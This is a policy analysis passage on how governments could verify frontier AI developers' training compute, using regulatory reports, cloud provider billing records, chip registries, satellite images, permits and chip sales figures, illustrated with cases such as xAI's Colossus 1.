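The United States came close to a regular reporting system. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information about industries important to national defence. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing large models. In September it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reports quarterly.

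A company would have had to notify the Bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs it planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies were above its thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 83 hours per company each quarter if there were 15.

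The proposal required its questions to cover training activities, security, ownership of the finished model and the results of safety tests. It did not list the exact number of operations. Heim and colleagues described the 2023 order as requiring developers to report total training compute, and the Bureau could have asked for it. But the only quantity of compute the order explicitly required was the total computing power of each large cluster.

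The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s would have fallen just short at that rate, but would have reached nearly twice the threshold at the chips' 8-bit rate. The proposal did not specify which number format to use. The Bureau did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A developer that counted this as one would have halved its total.

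After President Trump revoked the order, a second order (Federal Register, 2025) directed agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked one. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the revocation halted the proposed rules and the duty to submit safety test results. Two months before the revocation, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the quarterly rule as not finalised, and Commerce never completed it.

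Even a completed rule would not have informed the public, because the Defense Production Act generally bars the government from publishing what companies submit. The system also had no independent check. Heim and colleagues objected that the Act lets officials gather information for studies of an industry but gives them no clear way to verify it.

### What cloud providers could add up

Cloud providers already hold much of the evidence needed to check developers' compute reports, because they bill by the hour. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep records of very large customers and help regulators confirm what developers report. The 2023 executive order asked providers to report only foreign customers who trained large models, and Heim and colleagues would add domestic ones.

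A provider can use its billing records to calculate the most operations a customer could have run, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time the customer had them. It can then use measurements from the chips, the network or the power supply to estimate how many operations the chips performed. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, the maximum is about 1.0 × 10^26 operations. If the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed, they performed 3.1 × 10^25.

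That total can include several small training runs, or no training at all. Without reading the customer's code, a provider can look for the pattern of a large run, which keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. Serving a model to users produces constant internet traffic. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI workloads into ten types of model with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers who tested it had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of machine, and a 5% error rate could be too high when each mistake might send a regulator to an innocent customer.

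A developer can split a training run among several providers so that none of them counts all of it. If a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations and the developer does a third of the training at each of three providers, each counts about 6.7 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. Bank customers do something similar when they break up a large cash deposit to avoid a report.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers watch the rate of computing as well as the total. A run that takes 90 days to reach 10^26 operations averages 1.3 × 10^19 per second. A provider that hosts only the first 30 days sees a third of the total but the full rate. Watching the rate therefore catches a developer that moves the model from one provider to the next, but not one that trains at several providers at once, though such a run would be slow because the chips need to exchange results constantly. Catching it would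 require providers to share information about customers, which raises problems of privacy and competition law.

Heim and colleagues thought splitting would rarely be practical because they expected each new generation of models to need about ten times the compute of the last. A developer would then need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above existing models. This argument works well for a run of 10^27 operations, but a developer that wants 1.5 × 10^26 needs only two providers, so the scheme is weakest against companies that have just reached the threshold. Developers also now commonly use many suppliers. Anthropic has contracts with at least eight compute providers, so a single provider's records could understate Anthropic's runs even if the company had nothing to hide.

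A larger gap is that some developers provide their own computing, so no outside company bills them for it. At the end of 2025, three such developers, Google DeepMind, Meta's frontier laboratory and xAI, together had about half of the computing capacity that Epoch AI attributes to the five leading developers. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protection and rules like those for companies that own banks.

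Provider reports would also create a security risk. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a regulator with a full picture of frontier training would be an attractive target for spies, and that its staff could take secrets to competing firms. Providers could reduce this risk by keeping the records themselves and reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

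### Registering chips

Sastry and colleagues also describe an international registry of advanced AI chips. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and officials would audit the records to find missing chips. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove, and nobody has settled how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. Few companies can make these chips, so an unregistered supply would be hard to create.

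A chip registry would help most where financial records are poor. It would cover chips that a private company such as DeepSeek or a state-backed one such as Humain bought outright, if their governments or suppliers took part. But it would list owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Identifying who was using the chips would also require rental records, and even the combined records would not show what the chips were used for.

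No government runs a global registry of this kind. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The applications would have given officials a record of buyers abroad, which might have supplied part of the data, but they would not have covered the many chips that stay in the United States.

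### Satellite images, permits and chip sales

Large data centres are hard to hide, and outsiders can start measuring them before they open. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can count the cooling units in a satellite image and estimate how much heat they remove. Building permits give floor plans and dates, while generator permits and applications to electricity regulators give power capacity in megawatts.

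Suppose the cooling units at a site could support 250 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about 172,000 H100-equivalents if the building contains H100s, but about 302,000 if it contains the newer GB200s, and the image does not show which chips are inside. Sastry and colleagues add that most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and that a determined government could build underground, at much greater cost.

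Permits can understate a site's generating capacity, as at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. Thermal images suggested that nearly all of them were running. The permit the county later approved covered only 15 turbines with a capacity of about 247 megawatts, which left out more than 40% of the capacity at the site.

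The financial evidence came more than a year later, in SpaceX's prospectus, which reported about $6 billion of spending on Colossus in 2024. At Kohli and colleagues' cost of $21 million to $31 million per megawatt, including servers, that would pay for 190 to 290 megawatts, or about 130,000 to 200,000 H100s. xAI had announced 100,000 chips at the site in September 2024 and then began doubling the number, so the spending fits the announcements. The turbines could generate more power than these chips needed, but some may have been spares, and xAI kept adding chips in 2025.

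Outside estimates now put Colossus 1 at 280,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, so images, permits and accounts can establish a site's size fairly well. They provide little evidence of how much training happens there. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but Anthropic reportedly uses it mainly for inference, and an aerial photograph would look much the same before and after that change.

Epoch AI has revised its estimate even for xAI, the best-documented developer. In September 2026, its range for xAI's capacity at the end of 2025 had an upper limit of 700,000 H100-equivalents, which it later raised by about 13%.

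Chip sales provide a check on the total. Epoch AI's middle estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a plausible 38% to 51% of the 12 million to 16 million it estimates were running worldwide. But the check is loose, because the total would still fit if every developer were at the top of its range, which would bring it to 8.8 million.

Sales figures are even less useful for finding one hidden cluster. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would need 60,000 H100s, which is 0.3% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The uncertainty about how many chips were running is more than sixty times the size of that cluster.

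### Comparing the sources

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Verification | Can it show the size of a training run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securities filings | Good for listed companies; OpenAI only through its suppliers | One to three months after the period ends | Strong for audited accounts, weaker for other figures | Poor: estimates from spending can differ 36-fold |
| Direct reports to regulators | Good in the EU; none in force in the United States | Two weeks for an EU notification | Weak: the developer does the counting | Good, but the number is confidential |
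| Cloud provider reports (proposed) | About half of the leading developers' capacity | Days, in principle | Strong when the provider is independent | Fair: a ceiling for each provider |
| Satellite images and permits | Good for large sites, including those of private companies | Often visible before a site opens | Fair: anyone can repeat the estimate | Poor: a ceiling for each site |
| Chip sales, or a registry (proposed) | Nearly all advanced chips, if registration were complete | One to three months for sales figures | Fair for sales, potentially strong for a registry | Poor: a ceiling for each owner |

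Direct reports and provider records are the best pair of sources for catching an understated training run. If a developer reports 4 × 10^25 operations and its provider's measurements show 2 × 10^26 during the same months, the developer has to explain the difference. It might have run experiments or served customers on the same chips, and network traffic patterns would help test that explanation.

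The best way to check capacity is to compare filings with physical evidence. A campus that appears in satellite images but in no company's commitments may belong to a special-purpose vehicle or a private landlord. A large lease with no building on the site suggests the capacity will arrive late. Comparing filings with chip sales is a weaker check than it seems, because analysts estimate chip sales largely from the revenue chip makers report in their filings, so an error there would affect both.

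For Google, Meta and xAI, a regulator has only the developer's report and evidence about its sites. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak performs about 3.4 × 10^24 operations a day, so it needs about a month to reach 10^26. A developer that claimed to have reached that total there in ten days would be wrong. But a developer that trained for a month and reported only half the operations could say the chips had spent the rest of the time on other work. To disprove that, the regulator would need the company's logs, or an inspector with access to them.
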